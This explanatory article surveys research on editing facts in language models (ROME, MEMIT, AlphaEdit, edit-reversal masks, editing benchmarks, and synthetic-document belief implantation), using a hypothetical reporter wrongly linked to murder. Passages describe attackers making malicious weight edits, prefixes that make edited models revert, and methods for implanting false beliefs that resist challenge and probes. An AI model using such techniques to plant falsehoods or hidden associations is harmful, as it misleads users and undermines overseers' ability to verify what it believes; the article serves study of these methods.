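If ROME replaced a stored fact, it should work best in the layer that stores the fact. Hase and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They used tracing to estimate where each fact was stored, and edited it in nine layers, one at a time. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero.

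The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. The best layers to edit are therefore the same for nearly every fact, wherever tracing locates it. Tracing was no more useful for choosing a layer when the aim was to erase a fact.

The correlation was based on little variation in edit success, since ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement in every tested layer except the last. But that high success rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that an edit replaces a record in one place. Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit to one layer can override information that other layers add. They still credited causal tracing with showing that the last token of the subject matters, but they rejected using a fact's location to decide where to edit it.

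### One mask for many edits

If an edit overrides the old fact without erasing it, the fact should be recoverable. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for a single intervention that would recover the original facts after many unrelated edits.

Their tool was a mask M, a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited matrix. Multiplying the two position by position keeps a weight where the mask has a one and sets it to zero where the mask has a zero:

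masked matrix = (W + Δ) ⊙ M

The edits came from CounterFact. A typical one would make the model answer that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. For ROME, the researchers made 3,000 separate edits and trained one mask on all of them together. The training pushed the mask towards three goals:

- The old object should become more likely than the new one.
- The mask should set no more than about 10% of the weights to zero.
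- The model's output should otherwise stay close to that of the unedited model.

They then tested the mask on 1,700 edits they had not used to train it, because a mask trained on some edits would do little against others if every edit depended on its own set of weights. For MEMIT, they wrote 1,000 facts in one batch, trained a mask on only one of the edited layers and tested it on another 1,000 facts.

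| Model | Method | Weights set to zero in the masked layer | Unseen edits undone | Top answer same as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion weights | ROME | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion weights | MEMIT | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | ROME | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | MEMIT | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | ROME | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
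| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | MEMIT | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

An edit counts as "undone" if the old object was again more likely than the new one. Without the mask, at most 7.2% of the edits were undone in any setting, and almost none were in most settings. The last column is usually a stricter test, because the model's first choice has to match the unedited model's.

The unseen edits used the same ten relations as the training edits, such as a person's native language or profession, so the mask might have been partly specific to those relations. Holmov and colleagues tested the ROME mask on ten new relations. It undid 77% of the edits in GPT-2 XL but only 59% in Llama 3.2, down from 79% on the original ten. Much of the effect carries over to new kinds of fact, though in Llama part of it seems to depend on the relation.

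To find out what the mask removed, the researchers measured how much each layer contributed to the new answer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed about 35 times as much to the new answer as it normally did to the original one. Attention in later layers then concentrated on this signal and passed it on, while the later feed-forward layers behaved much the same for old and new facts. Applying the mask removed the surge in attention and left the feed-forward contributions almost unchanged. In Llama 3.2, the signal at the edited layer was weaker, but attention surged in the same way around layers 19 to 21.

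The researchers also applied the mask before editing and kept it in place while ROME computed the change. Edit success fell from 98% to 38%. They take this as evidence that ROME needs the masked weights, though more than a third of edits still succeeded without them. Setting a tenth of a layer's weights to zero could also hinder editing regardless of which weights are chosen, so a random mask of the same size would be a useful comparison.

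Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact instead of overwriting it. In one sense this follows from the arithmetic, because the edited matrix is W + Δ and anyone who knows Δ can subtract it to recover the original model. The mask is stronger evidence, because one fixed pattern of zeros works on thousands of edits without any record of what each one changed. But it does not show that the edited layer itself kept the old fact. The model could be retrieving radium from other layers that the edit never touched, which would fit the idea that many layers contribute to a fact.

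For someone in Lindt's position, whether the old association survives the edit matters more than where it is stored. Much of the research on reversing edits is about security. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026), for example, aims to undo edits by attackers, who are drawn to locate-then-edit methods because they are simple and effective. A method that can undo a malicious edit might also undo a correction and restore the false association.

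How well the result applies to Lindt is uncertain. The experiments found the mechanism in models of up to 7 billion weights, a small fraction of the size of leading systems. They also replaced true facts with invented ones. The training data probably linked Marie Curie to radium in many kinds of text, whereas Lindt's association with murder came mostly from bylines. That association might be easier to suppress because no document supports it directly, or harder because 400 reports contributed to it. Holmov and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit, so its edits could depend on different weights.

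### When the old answer comes back

Nobody needs a trained mask to bring back an old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, did it by adding ordinary text to the prompt. They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain question but returns to the old one after a suitable prefix. With a for the added text, o for the old object and o* for the new one, a superficial edit has this pattern:

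- prompt about (s, r) → o*
- a + the same prompt → o

Each prefix was a Wikipedia summary of the old object, the old object repeated, or a question containing the old claim. For example, after an edit that replaced Joe Biden with Donald Trump as president, the prefix "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" made the model answer "Joe Biden" again.

After an AlphaEdit edit, Llama 3 gave the new answer to every plain prompt in the test with Wikipedia summaries. When the summary preceded the prompt, the model returned to the old answer in 72.5% of cases, compared with 55.0% for ROME and 52.8% for MEMIT. With the question as the prefix, it returned to the old answer in 34.5% to 38.4% of cases across the three methods. Xie and colleagues built the test from cases in which an edit by ROME, MEMIT or an older method had already reverted, so these percentages compare the methods on vulnerable facts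 and don't estimate how often edits fail in general.

In models of up to 14 billion weights, attention in later layers was again important, this time in producing the old answer. A few attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, carried the old answer to the end of the prompt. Switching these heads off in Llama 3 after ROME edits lowered the average probability of the old answer from 57.2% to 35.6%, but raised that of the new answer only from 16.5% to 20.7%. Information about the old fact had therefore survived the edit, and it reached the output through other routes as well as these heads.

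An edit that passes every test without the prefixes could still fail in normal use, because people ask about court cases in much the same way as the prefixed prompts. A user who has seen the false claim would naturally ask, "Was Mara Lindt convicted of murder?", which names the old object. A chatbot with web search could also retrieve one of her trial reports, which would put text about murder before the question.

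## Benchmark tests: what else changes when one fact is edited

Even when an edit successfully changes its target fact, it may also change facts that should have stayed the same, or leave in place facts that should have changed with it. Researchers test for both problems with benchmarks, which are collections of edits with test questions and expected answers. Scores vary widely between benchmarks, mostly because the benchmarks differ in how closely the questions relate to the edited fact and how strictly researchers mark the answers.

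### Neighbour prompts in CounterFact

In CounterFact, the collection that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, the locality score comes from neighbour prompts. A neighbour is a different subject with the same relation and the same old object. If an edit moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, its neighbours are other Seattle landmarks, which should stay in Seattle. For an edit (s, r, o → o*), the score is:

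locality = share of prompts about (s′, r) that the model still completes with o

Here s′ is a different subject for which (s′, r, o) is true. Lindt's false object is murder, so her neighbours in this test are real murderers. The score would drop if the edit also made the model stop identifying them as murderers. It would not drop if the model now got Lindt's birthplace wrong or falsely said that one of her colleagues had been convicted, because neither error involves a real murderer.

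A locality score means little without the unedited model's score for comparison. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, let models write out their answers and checked whether each answer contained the expected object. The diffusion model LLaDA gave the right object for only 19% of neighbour prompts after a batch of 500 edits, but its score before the edits was only 18%. Checking whether an answer contains a word would also be unreliable in Lindt's case, because "She was never convicted of murder" contains the word "murder".

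CounterFact is easier than Lindt's case in one respect. About 98% of its target objects are a single token in Llama 3, while "court reporter" is probably at least two. To test longer objects, Park and Jo used a different collection of facts. In Llama 3, the success rate fell from 98% for one-token objects to 89% for four-token objects, so length alone should only slightly reduce the success rate of an edit to Lindt's occupation. In LLaDA, the success rate fell from 92% to 27%.

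### RippleEdits and MQuAKE

Cohen and colleagues built the benchmark RippleEdits to test facts related to the edited one. It has 2,000 edits that add recent facts and 2,000 that replace a true object with an invented one. They wrote rules by hand for 54 relations so a program could work out which other facts should change. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions on average.

Suppose an editor removes Lindt's conviction and writes in her occupation, court reporter. Suppose also that she lectures part-time and has just won a journalism prize. Questions modelled on the six criteria of RippleEdits could look like this:

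| Criterion | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | How long was Mara Lindt's prison sentence? | She had none |
| Compositionality I | Where do people with Mara Lindt's occupation work? | In courtrooms |
| Compositionality II | What is the occupation of the prize's latest winner? | Court reporter |
| Subject aliasing | What is M. Lindt's occupation? | Court reporter |
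| Preservation | What is Mara Lindt's occupation, apart from court reporter? | Lecturer |
| Relation specificity | Where was Mara Lindt born? | The same town as before |

The two kinds of compositionality differ in where the edited fact comes in the chain. In the first, the model starts from Lindt and continues past her new occupation. In the second, it starts from another subject, the prize, and passes through Lindt:

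- Compositionality I: (s, r, o*) and (o*, r′, z) give (s, r then r′, z)
- Compositionality II: (s′, r′, s) and (s, r, o*) give (s′, r′ then r, o*)

The question about the prison sentence would not fit the real benchmark, because Cohen and colleagues mark an answer as correct if the expected object appears within 20 tokens, and a prison sentence that never existed has no object to look for. They also treat a new occupation as an addition to a list, since a person can have several. If the model already listed "murderer" among Lindt's occupations, the edit could add "court reporter" beside it, and none of the six criteria would test whether "murderer" had been removed.

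The researchers scored only edits that had taken effect, and only questions that the unedited model had answered correctly. Without this filter, a model could fail the question about Lindt's birthplace because it could not answer it even before the edit. But the filter also leaves each model with a different subset of questions. For the recent facts, an average of 29% of the questions remained for GPT-2 XL and 55% for GPT-3, so a difference between two models' scores may partly reflect how hard their questions were.

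The original results, from 2023, were poor. Average accuracy for the weight-editing methods was between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the type of edit. These are the averages for GPT-2 XL with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a separate network to compute the edits:

| Criterion | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 26.5% | 29.0% | 39.1% |
| Compositionality I | 37.9% | 35.3% | 17.0% |
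| Compositionality II | 37.7% | 39.1% | 13.6% |
| Relation specificity | 37.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |

The last row is the most worrying for Lindt. It covers facts about the edited subject that the model knew before the edit and that should not have changed, and more than 60% of them were wrong afterwards. Only subject aliasing scored well, with at least 86.8% in every setting, so a correction would probably also apply when the name is written "M. Lindt".

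ROME did better on larger models, across a range from 345 million to 20 billion weights. Logical generalisation tests whether the logical consequences of an edit also change. In GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on this test for random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, possibly because more facts depend on each edit. Lindt is not a celebrity, so an edit about her may generalise better.

Cohen and colleagues also sorted 200 wrong answers that LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights, gave after ROME edits. The model gave the old answer in 20.5% of cases, something like "unknown" in 45%, and a wrong object or unrelated text in 34.5%. All of these count as failures, but "unknown" would be an improvement for a question about Lindt's prison sentence.

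The method that scored best put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", and left the weights unchanged. It beat ROME by 29 points in LLaMA. A company could correct the false association about Lindt in the same way, but the association would remain in the weights and could still affect answers whenever the prompt lacked the correction.

MQuAKE, which Zhong and colleagues also published in 2023, has longer chains of two, three or four steps. A three-step question about Lindt could be "Where do people with the same occupation as the prize's latest winner work?" The model has to get from the prize to Lindt, from Lindt to her occupation and from there to the courtroom. *RIPPLECOT* (2024), which tries to improve such answers by putting worked reasoning in the prompt, describes the results as getting worse with each added step.

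*RIPPLECOT* also describes two-step questions as the hardest part of RippleEdits, while *ChainEdit* (2025) says logical generalisation is the hardest. The GPT-2 XL results support both descriptions, because MEND did worst on two-step questions, and ROME and MEMIT did worst on logical generalisation.

### Why early scores flattered the methods

RippleEdits measures how a successful edit affects related facts, but later work cast doubt on how many edits had succeeded. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, collected 19,249 ordinary questions from three question-answering datasets into a benchmark called QAEdit. They edited a model only on questions it had answered wrongly, then asked each question again as a user might. Six methods corrected an average of 38.5% of the errors in Llama 2, compared with about 96% under the usual scoring.

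Yang and colleagues traced the gap to four habits of earlier tests:

- The test repeated the exact prompt used for the edit, with no other text around it.
- While the model was answering, the test supplied the correct earlier words of the answer, a practice called teacher forcing. If the target was "court reporter" and the model began with "convicted", the test would still supply "court" and check whether "reporter" came next.
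- The test cut off the answer at the length of the target. "Court reporter convicted of murder" would count as correct, because the cut comes after "reporter".
- The score gave partial credit for each matching token.

The measurements used 3,000 questions and Llama 3. The table combines the results into a sequence in which each row keeps the changes from the rows above. FT-M fine-tunes a single layer on the new answer. WISE stores edits in a second copy of part of the model's memory, and GRACE stores them in a lookup table outside the weights.

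| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| A short instruction precedes the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| Another model marks the answer right or wrong | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| The answer runs to its natural end | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

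The last change lowers ROME's score the most. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. On the full set of questions that Llama 3 had got wrong, ROME (69.1%) and MEMIT (64.9%) had higher final scores, but WISE reached only 12.1% and GRACE 1.8%. The instruction in the second row was only "Please answer the question", and what real users type varies far more than that.

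Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found that common benchmarks also inflated scores by including questions that the model could already answer. On three of them, Llama 2 scored between 37% and 61% before any edit. The researchers therefore built HalluEditBench from facts in Wikidata, a public database, keeping only those that a given model got wrong. They sampled about 2,000 of these errors for each of three models, so every method starts with a score of zero.

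| Method | Score on the three older benchmarks (Llama 2) | Usual rank on HalluEditBench |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | not tested | 1 |
| New fact placed in the prompt | not tested | 2 |
| LoRA, which trains small added matrices | 100% | 3 |
| ROME | 95.9–97.4% | 4 |
| MEMIT | 94.7–97.1% | 5 |
| FT-M | 99.98–100% | 6 |
| FT-L, an earlier and more restricted form of FT-M | 53.8–66.7% | 7 |

FT-M was nearly perfect on the older benchmarks but corrected only about 60% of the verified errors in Llama 2 and in Mistral. Yang and colleagues measured a similar rate, 61.1%, for FT-M in Llama 2.

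GRACE came first on HalluEditBench but last on QAEdit, probably because of how the questions were worded. The efficacy questions in HalluEditBench repeat the question used to make the edit, and GRACE depends on recognising that question. When Huang, Chen and colleagues reworded the questions, reversed them or turned them into yes-or-no questions, GRACE did worse than the unedited model. Since nobody can predict how users will ask about Lindt, the QAEdit result is the better guide to her case.

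On HalluEditBench too, most methods scored below the unedited model on chained questions of two to six steps, and placing the fact in the prompt helped only slightly. The unedited models got some of these longer questions right despite failing the simple question, so they may have memorised some of the answers separately. A model could likewise stop saying that Lindt was convicted and still produce an article about her years in prison.

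### Near and distant questions

The studies also seem to disagree about locality. Yang and colleagues paired each edit with an unrelated question, such as when London's clock tower was built. After single ROME edits, Llama 3 scored 92.0% on these questions. FT-M had the lowest score, 61.0%.

Huang, Chen and colleagues instead asked about other facts concerning the edited subject. After editing the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago, for example, they asked for the country's capital. With every method except FT-M and the added prompt, fewer than 40% of Llama 3's and Mistral's answers stayed the same. The RippleEdits figures for relation specificity are similar, although they come from older models and were scored differently.

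Both results fit the calculation that facts about one person have nearly the same key. Editing what the model stores about Lindt's conviction would probably not affect its answers about London's clock tower, but it could well change its answer about her birthplace. A high locality score should therefore reassure her only if the test questions were about her.

Making many edits can change even facts far from the edited ones. This matters because a company that corrected a false association about one reporter would soon hear from others. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, the average success rate across methods and models fell to about 9%. ROME and MEMIT got at most 0.2% of the new answers right, and their locality was also close to zero. MEMIT did better when it made all the edits in one batch, but no method reached 30% in the batch experiments with 1,000 edits.

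### Predicting which facts an edit will disturb

A developer cannot test every fact in a model after each edit, so it would help to know in advance which ones are at risk. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argued that ripple effects come mainly from correlations in a model's internal representations, which need not match connections a person would see. If so, an edit to a political fact could disturb a fact about music.

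Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, turned this idea into a forecast. Their method, CLaRE, runs the unedited model on two facts and takes the hidden state at the last token of each subject. It uses the last of the layers that causal tracing marks as important for recalling facts. The overlap between facts i and j is the cosine of the angle between their hidden states:

overlap(i, j) = (hᵢ · hⱼ) / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖)

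A value of 1 means the two states point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The method requires no editing or training, so it can compare thousands of facts. Baser and colleagues applied it to 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects.

To check the forecast, they took 1,000 pairs per model, each with one edited fact and one that should have stayed the same. They measured how far the edit moved the log-probability of the second fact's original answer:

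shift = |log p(answer; θ′) − log p(answer; θ)|

They then computed the rank correlation between overlap and shift, which is 1 if ranking the pairs by overlap gives the same order as ranking them by shift. The older method in the table, GradSim, compares the weight changes that training on each fact would cause.

| Editing method, in Llama 3 | Correlation with CLaRE | Correlation with GradSim |
|---|---|---|
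| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| RECT | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| ROME | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| PRUNE | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.70 | 0.34 |

RECT and PRUNE are two other weight-editing methods. CLaRE did slightly better in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and better still in all three models when the researchers measured the shift across the model's whole output instead of one answer. These correlations are strong, but the choice of pairs may have raised them. Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a broad range of shifts, and a random sample could be harder to rank because most of its shifts might be tiny.

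In Lindt's case, the forecast would be most useful for predicting which facts about other people the edit might change. A developer could compare her name with every other name in a large collection and find the people with the greatest overlap, who might be colleagues or complete strangers. The developer could then add facts about them to the set that AlphaEdit protects, or at least test those facts after the edit.

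CLaRE cannot rank the facts about Lindt. In a left-to-right model, all prompts that begin with her name have the same hidden state at the last token of her name, so their overlap is exactly 1. The score also cannot separate wanted changes from unwanted ones. It predicts that her prison sentence and her birthplace will both change, although only the prison sentence should.

### Changes that should spread and leaks that should not

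Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured wanted and unwanted changes separately. For each edit they listed the related facts that should change and those that should stay, and computed two rates:

- spread = facts that changed to the right new answer / all facts that should change
- leak = facts that were right before the edit and wrong after it / all facts that should stay

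One study tested five editing methods on RippleEdits with GPT-J. Among them, PMET is a variant of MEMIT, and GLAME uses a graph of related facts to plan the edit.

| Method | Spread | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |

On average, edits damaged about the same percentage of the facts they should have left alone as they corrected of the facts they should have changed. The damage could be greater than measured, because a fact that the model got wrong before the edit cannot count as damaged. AlphaEdit did the most damage, despite its guarantee to preserve a sample of Wikipedia facts, probably because the facts in this test are more closely related to the edited fact.

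Next, the researchers looked for features of a fact's surroundings that correlated with spread or leak. Spread was highest when the keys of the edited fact and its related facts were moderately close. When they were very close, spread could fall because one change to the weights had to produce several different answers. Leak rose steadily with closeness and was also higher where the facts that should stay unchanged were densely packed. Huang, Liu and colleagues call these patterns correlations because they did not vary the features experimentally.

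Their own method, JNO, plans the new values for all the related facts together before it changes any weights. It minimises:

Σ −log p(oᵢ* | vᵢ) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ) ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

- The first sum is small when each planned value vᵢ produces its new answer oᵢ*.
- The second limits the size of each change. The limit is tighter if dᵢ is large, meaning that the key kᵢ is close to the key of a fact that should stay.
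- The third keeps two planned values similar if their keys are close, in which case sᵢⱼ is large.
- α and β set how much the second and third sums count.

JNO cancels the edit if the planned values fail to produce the new answers. JNO improved both spread and preservation on RippleEdits by at least 7.0%.

Lindt is an extreme case for this method. Her conviction and her prison sentence share a key when the prompts start with her name, so the third sum pushes their planned values together. Her birthplace shares that key too, which brings dᵢ to its maximum of 1. Huang, Liu and colleagues also derive a limit on how far an edit can move a value while leaving the protected values exactly as they were:

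‖change‖ ≤ B ‖kᵢ‖ √(1 − dᵢ²)

B is the maximum strength of the weight change. When dᵢ = 1, the limit is zero. This is the same conflict that stops AlphaEdit from protecting Lindt's birthplace while it edits her conviction. JNO might make no edit, which would protect the other facts about her but leave the false conviction in place.

### Which other facts should change?

All these scores require a list of facts that should change and a list of facts that should stay. Hase and colleagues argue that such lists are often impossible to draw up. Their 2024 paper lists twelve open problems with model editing, including that some edits have many unknown consequences. Editing research borrowed its goal from the philosophy of belief revision. In that field, a reasoner who accepts a new claim should adjust other beliefs to fit, but the claim alone rarely determines which adjustments to make.

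This quickly becomes a problem in Lindt's case. Suppose the model says that she stood trial for a stabbing and went to prison, and the editor specifies only that she was not convicted.

The trial could have ended in an acquittal, it could have had a different defendant, or the model could have invented it. The trial reports support the second possibility, but the instruction is consistent with all three. An edit that produced "Lindt was acquitted" would follow the instruction but still imply that she had stood trial.

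What should change about the real defendant depends on what the model said about him before the correction. If it already named him as the attacker, nothing about him should change. If it named Lindt instead, removing Lindt leaves no attacker named, and the defendant's name has to come from another source. If it described the two as accomplices, the correction should remove the claim that the defendant had a partner but keep his conviction.

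Lindt's profession does not follow from the correction, since most people without convictions are not court reporters. But someone who had read the 400 reports would see that her name keeps appearing beside crimes because of her job, and would also doubt similar claims about other reporters. If a model likewise stopped calling one of Lindt's colleagues a convict, a locality test that only counted unchanged answers about other people would score the improvement as damage.

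Researchers can reply that a benchmark needs to include only the clear consequences of an edit. RippleEdits largely follows this approach by using a fixed list of relations and a limit of two steps. Cohen and colleagues checked 200 of its questions by hand and found that all of them made sense, but they concede that it is hard to determine automatically which more distant facts an edit should affect. For Lindt, the clear consequences would include that the model no longer reports the invented prison sentence, still gives the same birthplace, and gives the same answers when the name is written "M. Lindt".

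This reply is good enough for comparing methods. If ROME changes Lindt's birthplace and another method doesn't, the second is better in that respect, regardless of what the model should say about the trial. The reply is less helpful to an editor deciding what the model should say about the trial, because the benchmark leaves out the questions the editor needs guidance on. The editor can avoid some of the uncertainty by writing a fuller correction, for example that Lindt reported on the trial and that a named man was convicted. But this turns one edit into several, some of which would share Lindt's key.

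### Invented facts and learned errors

Even the comparison of methods may not apply to Lindt's case. CounterFact and half of RippleEdits replace true facts with invented ones, often about well-known subjects. An invented fact contradicts much of what the model has learned. If an edit places Rome in France, for example, the facts about the Colosseum and the local language still imply that Rome is in Italy. Lindt's correction agrees with related facts, since a staff list and a conference programme already present her as a journalist. Her edit could therefore spread more easily to other facts about her.

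QAEdit and HalluEditBench come closer to correcting a false association, because their edits replace real errors with true answers. But nobody knows where those errors came from. When Llama 3 gave "Pierrepont Hill" as the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago, the answer may have been a guess. Replacing a guess could be much easier than correcting an association the model learned from hundreds of reports, and a benchmark that mixes the two has no separate score for learned associations.

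In a suitable test, researchers would train one model on trial reports with a reporter's byline and a second model without those reports. Before editing the first model, they would confirm that it calls the reporter a criminal. After the edit, they could ask both models about the trial, the defendant and other facts about the reporter. Comparing their answers would show which false claims came from the reports. The reports would also provide the correct answers to questions that the instruction "not convicted" leaves open.

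## Belief tests: weight edits compared with new training documents

Benchmark questions about an edit are mostly short and direct, so a model could pass them and still use the old fact in longer tasks. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) looks for this kind of gap by measuring "belief depth", which is how much an implanted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary pretraining.

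The study compared three ways of implanting a fact: prompting, editing the weights with AlphaEdit, and synthetic document fine-tuning. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model further on many generated documents that all presuppose the fact.

### Three measures of belief depth

The first measure is generality, or whether the model uses the fact in tasks that never mention it. One of the implanted facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The researchers asked the model for code to run a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The estimate depends on the fact only indirectly, because baking temperature affects how long ovens last.

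Robustness is whether the model sticks to the fact when challenged. In one test, the system prompt told the model it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In others, the model had to find the error in a text that asserted the fact, or defend the fact for four turns against Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that pointed out contradictions.

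One false fact was that Kansas voters approved a 2022 amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution, when in fact they rejected it. After the warning about false training, the model trained on documents still reported that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted model retracted the claim. The AlphaEdit model also gave the true result, but the edit seems not to have worked in the first place.

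The third measure uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads a hidden state h and estimates whether the model represents a statement as true:

p(true | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The researchers fitted the probe's parameters, w and b, to 200 true and false statements about unrelated topics, such as whether a named airline is a company. They then applied the probe to both versions of each implanted fact. They counted an implant as successful if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false.

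The researchers also used a second, stricter probe to look for any direction in the hidden states that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and added 20 topics they had not implanted. For each of the 60 topics, they trained the probe on the other 59 and tested it on the one left out.

### Results by method and by class of fact

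The main experiments implanted 24 facts, one at a time, in the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.3. Each fact had a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. Such a description can specify consequences that the claim alone leaves open, such as whether a year would still have the same length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance.

For the prompting method, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive prompts per fact, and the researchers kept the best. For AlphaEdit, they split the description into single-sentence edits. For document training, a language model planned different types of text, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The training data also included 40,000 ordinary web pages.

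| Test | Prompt | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect tasks and estimates | Mostly used the false fact | Mostly did not use it | Mostly used it |
| Challenge | Often gave it up | Did poorly | Mostly kept it |
| Ordinary probe | Mostly read it as true | Did poorly | Mostly read it as true |
| Stricter probe | Detected the falsehood | Detected the falsehood | Missed the most plausible falsehoods |

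How well the documents worked depended on how plausible the fact was:

| Class of fact | Number | Example | Result of document training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days | All five passed the stricter probe |
| Events before it ends | 5 | Kansas voters approved the amendment | Withstood challenge, and three of five passed the stricter probe |
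| Subtle technical errors | 5 | Roman concrete seals its cracks with methane from the air | Withstood challenge, but the stricter probe detected them |
| Egregious errors | 9 | Cakes bake at 450°F | Often appeared in answers, but some collapsed under criticism |

The results in the first row are less impressive than they look, because the unedited model already tended to give the false version of these events. In the last row, a model trained to accept the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

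Longer reasoning rarely led the model to reject the implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues repeated the document training on Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before answering, and told it to look for contradictions. It switched from the implanted fact to the true one in at most 10% of its reasoning, even though it sometimes acknowledged that 350°F was the common advice.

### Why the weight edits did poorly

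AlphaEdit changes the value stored under a subject's key, so it needs a subject and an object. The Kansas story is hard to split into such pairs. "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" is short but does not identify the amendment. "The 2022 Kansas abortion amendment" identifies it, but the hidden state at the end of this longer subject also carries information about all the words before it, and the edit attaches the new object to that combined information. Generating more rewordings of each claim and editing them all did not consistently improve the results.

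The small size of the edits is probably not the reason. Slocum and colleagues also trained on the documents using adapters (small added matrices) that were rank-one, like ROME's Δ. These did much worse than larger adapters after one pass through the documents, but implanted the facts strongly after ten. So a small change can have a deep effect if it is learned from many texts, although adapters usually alter more layers than AlphaEdit does.

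The variety of the documents also mattered. With the total fixed at 40,000, the researchers compared paraphrases of a single description with documents written from many different instructions. Both worked about equally well on direct questions, but the varied documents did much better on indirect ones, presumably because the model had to use the fact in many settings during training.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit in Lindt's case. AlphaEdit was designed for short associations like "Mara Lindt is a court reporter", so this edit might go deeper than one about a referendum. But a fuller correction that also explained whose trial it was and why her name was on the report would have the same problem as the Kansas story.

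### What a correction by documents would involve

To correct the error about Lindt this way, a developer would generate thousands of texts in which she is a court reporter, such as profiles, staff directories, lectures on courtroom journalism, and letters from readers about her articles. Some would name the man convicted of the stabbing, so the model would also learn how the trial ended.

The implanted facts usually began to appear in answers after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Generating the full set of 40,000 documents cost about $80, so cost is unlikely to be an obstacle.

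Accuracy is a bigger problem. The training works because the documents are varied, but a language model asked for 40,000 varied texts about one local journalist will soon run out of facts and start inventing them. This didn't matter in the experiments, where the facts being taught were already false, but the trained models repeated the invented details as supporting evidence. A correction could therefore remove the false claim that Lindt was convicted and introduce a new one, such as a prize Lindt never won. Restricting the documents to verified facts would avoid this, but would also make them less varied.

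The model might also begin to mention her too often. In one experiment, a model that had learned a false story about the drug Relyvrio brought it up when asked how regulators assess treatments for rare neurological diseases. Slocum and colleagues reduced this effect by adding the ordinary web pages and putting a fixed marker at the start of each document, which the model saw but did not learn to produce. The trained models still mentioned the implanted subjects somewhat more than the original model did.

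A web search that returned a page repeating the old accusation against Lindt could also override even a deep correction. When a simulated search returned the true account of an implanted fact, the trained models dropped the false version far more often. A search that returned the false account also changed the unedited model's answers, so the effect did not depend on the search result being true.

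### When true and false documents compete

The next round of training might still include Lindt's trial reports alongside the new documents. It is hard to predict which would have more influence, but Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) measured something similar in *Layer of Truth*. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on texts about 52 well-known facts. They varied the share of texts that gave a false answer, such as that the fastest animal is the tiger.

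They define a belief as a preference between two answers:

preference = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

A negative value means that the model prefers the false answer. They also sorted the models' written answers into correct, false and ambiguous:

| Share of texts with the false answer | Share of false answers after training |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
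| 90–100% | Over 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives the figure of over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results do not support that figure at 50%. Ambiguous answers mostly stayed between 25% and 35%, so the training replaced correct answers with false ones more than it made the models unsure. Models tended to keep their preference for many training steps and then switch within a few.

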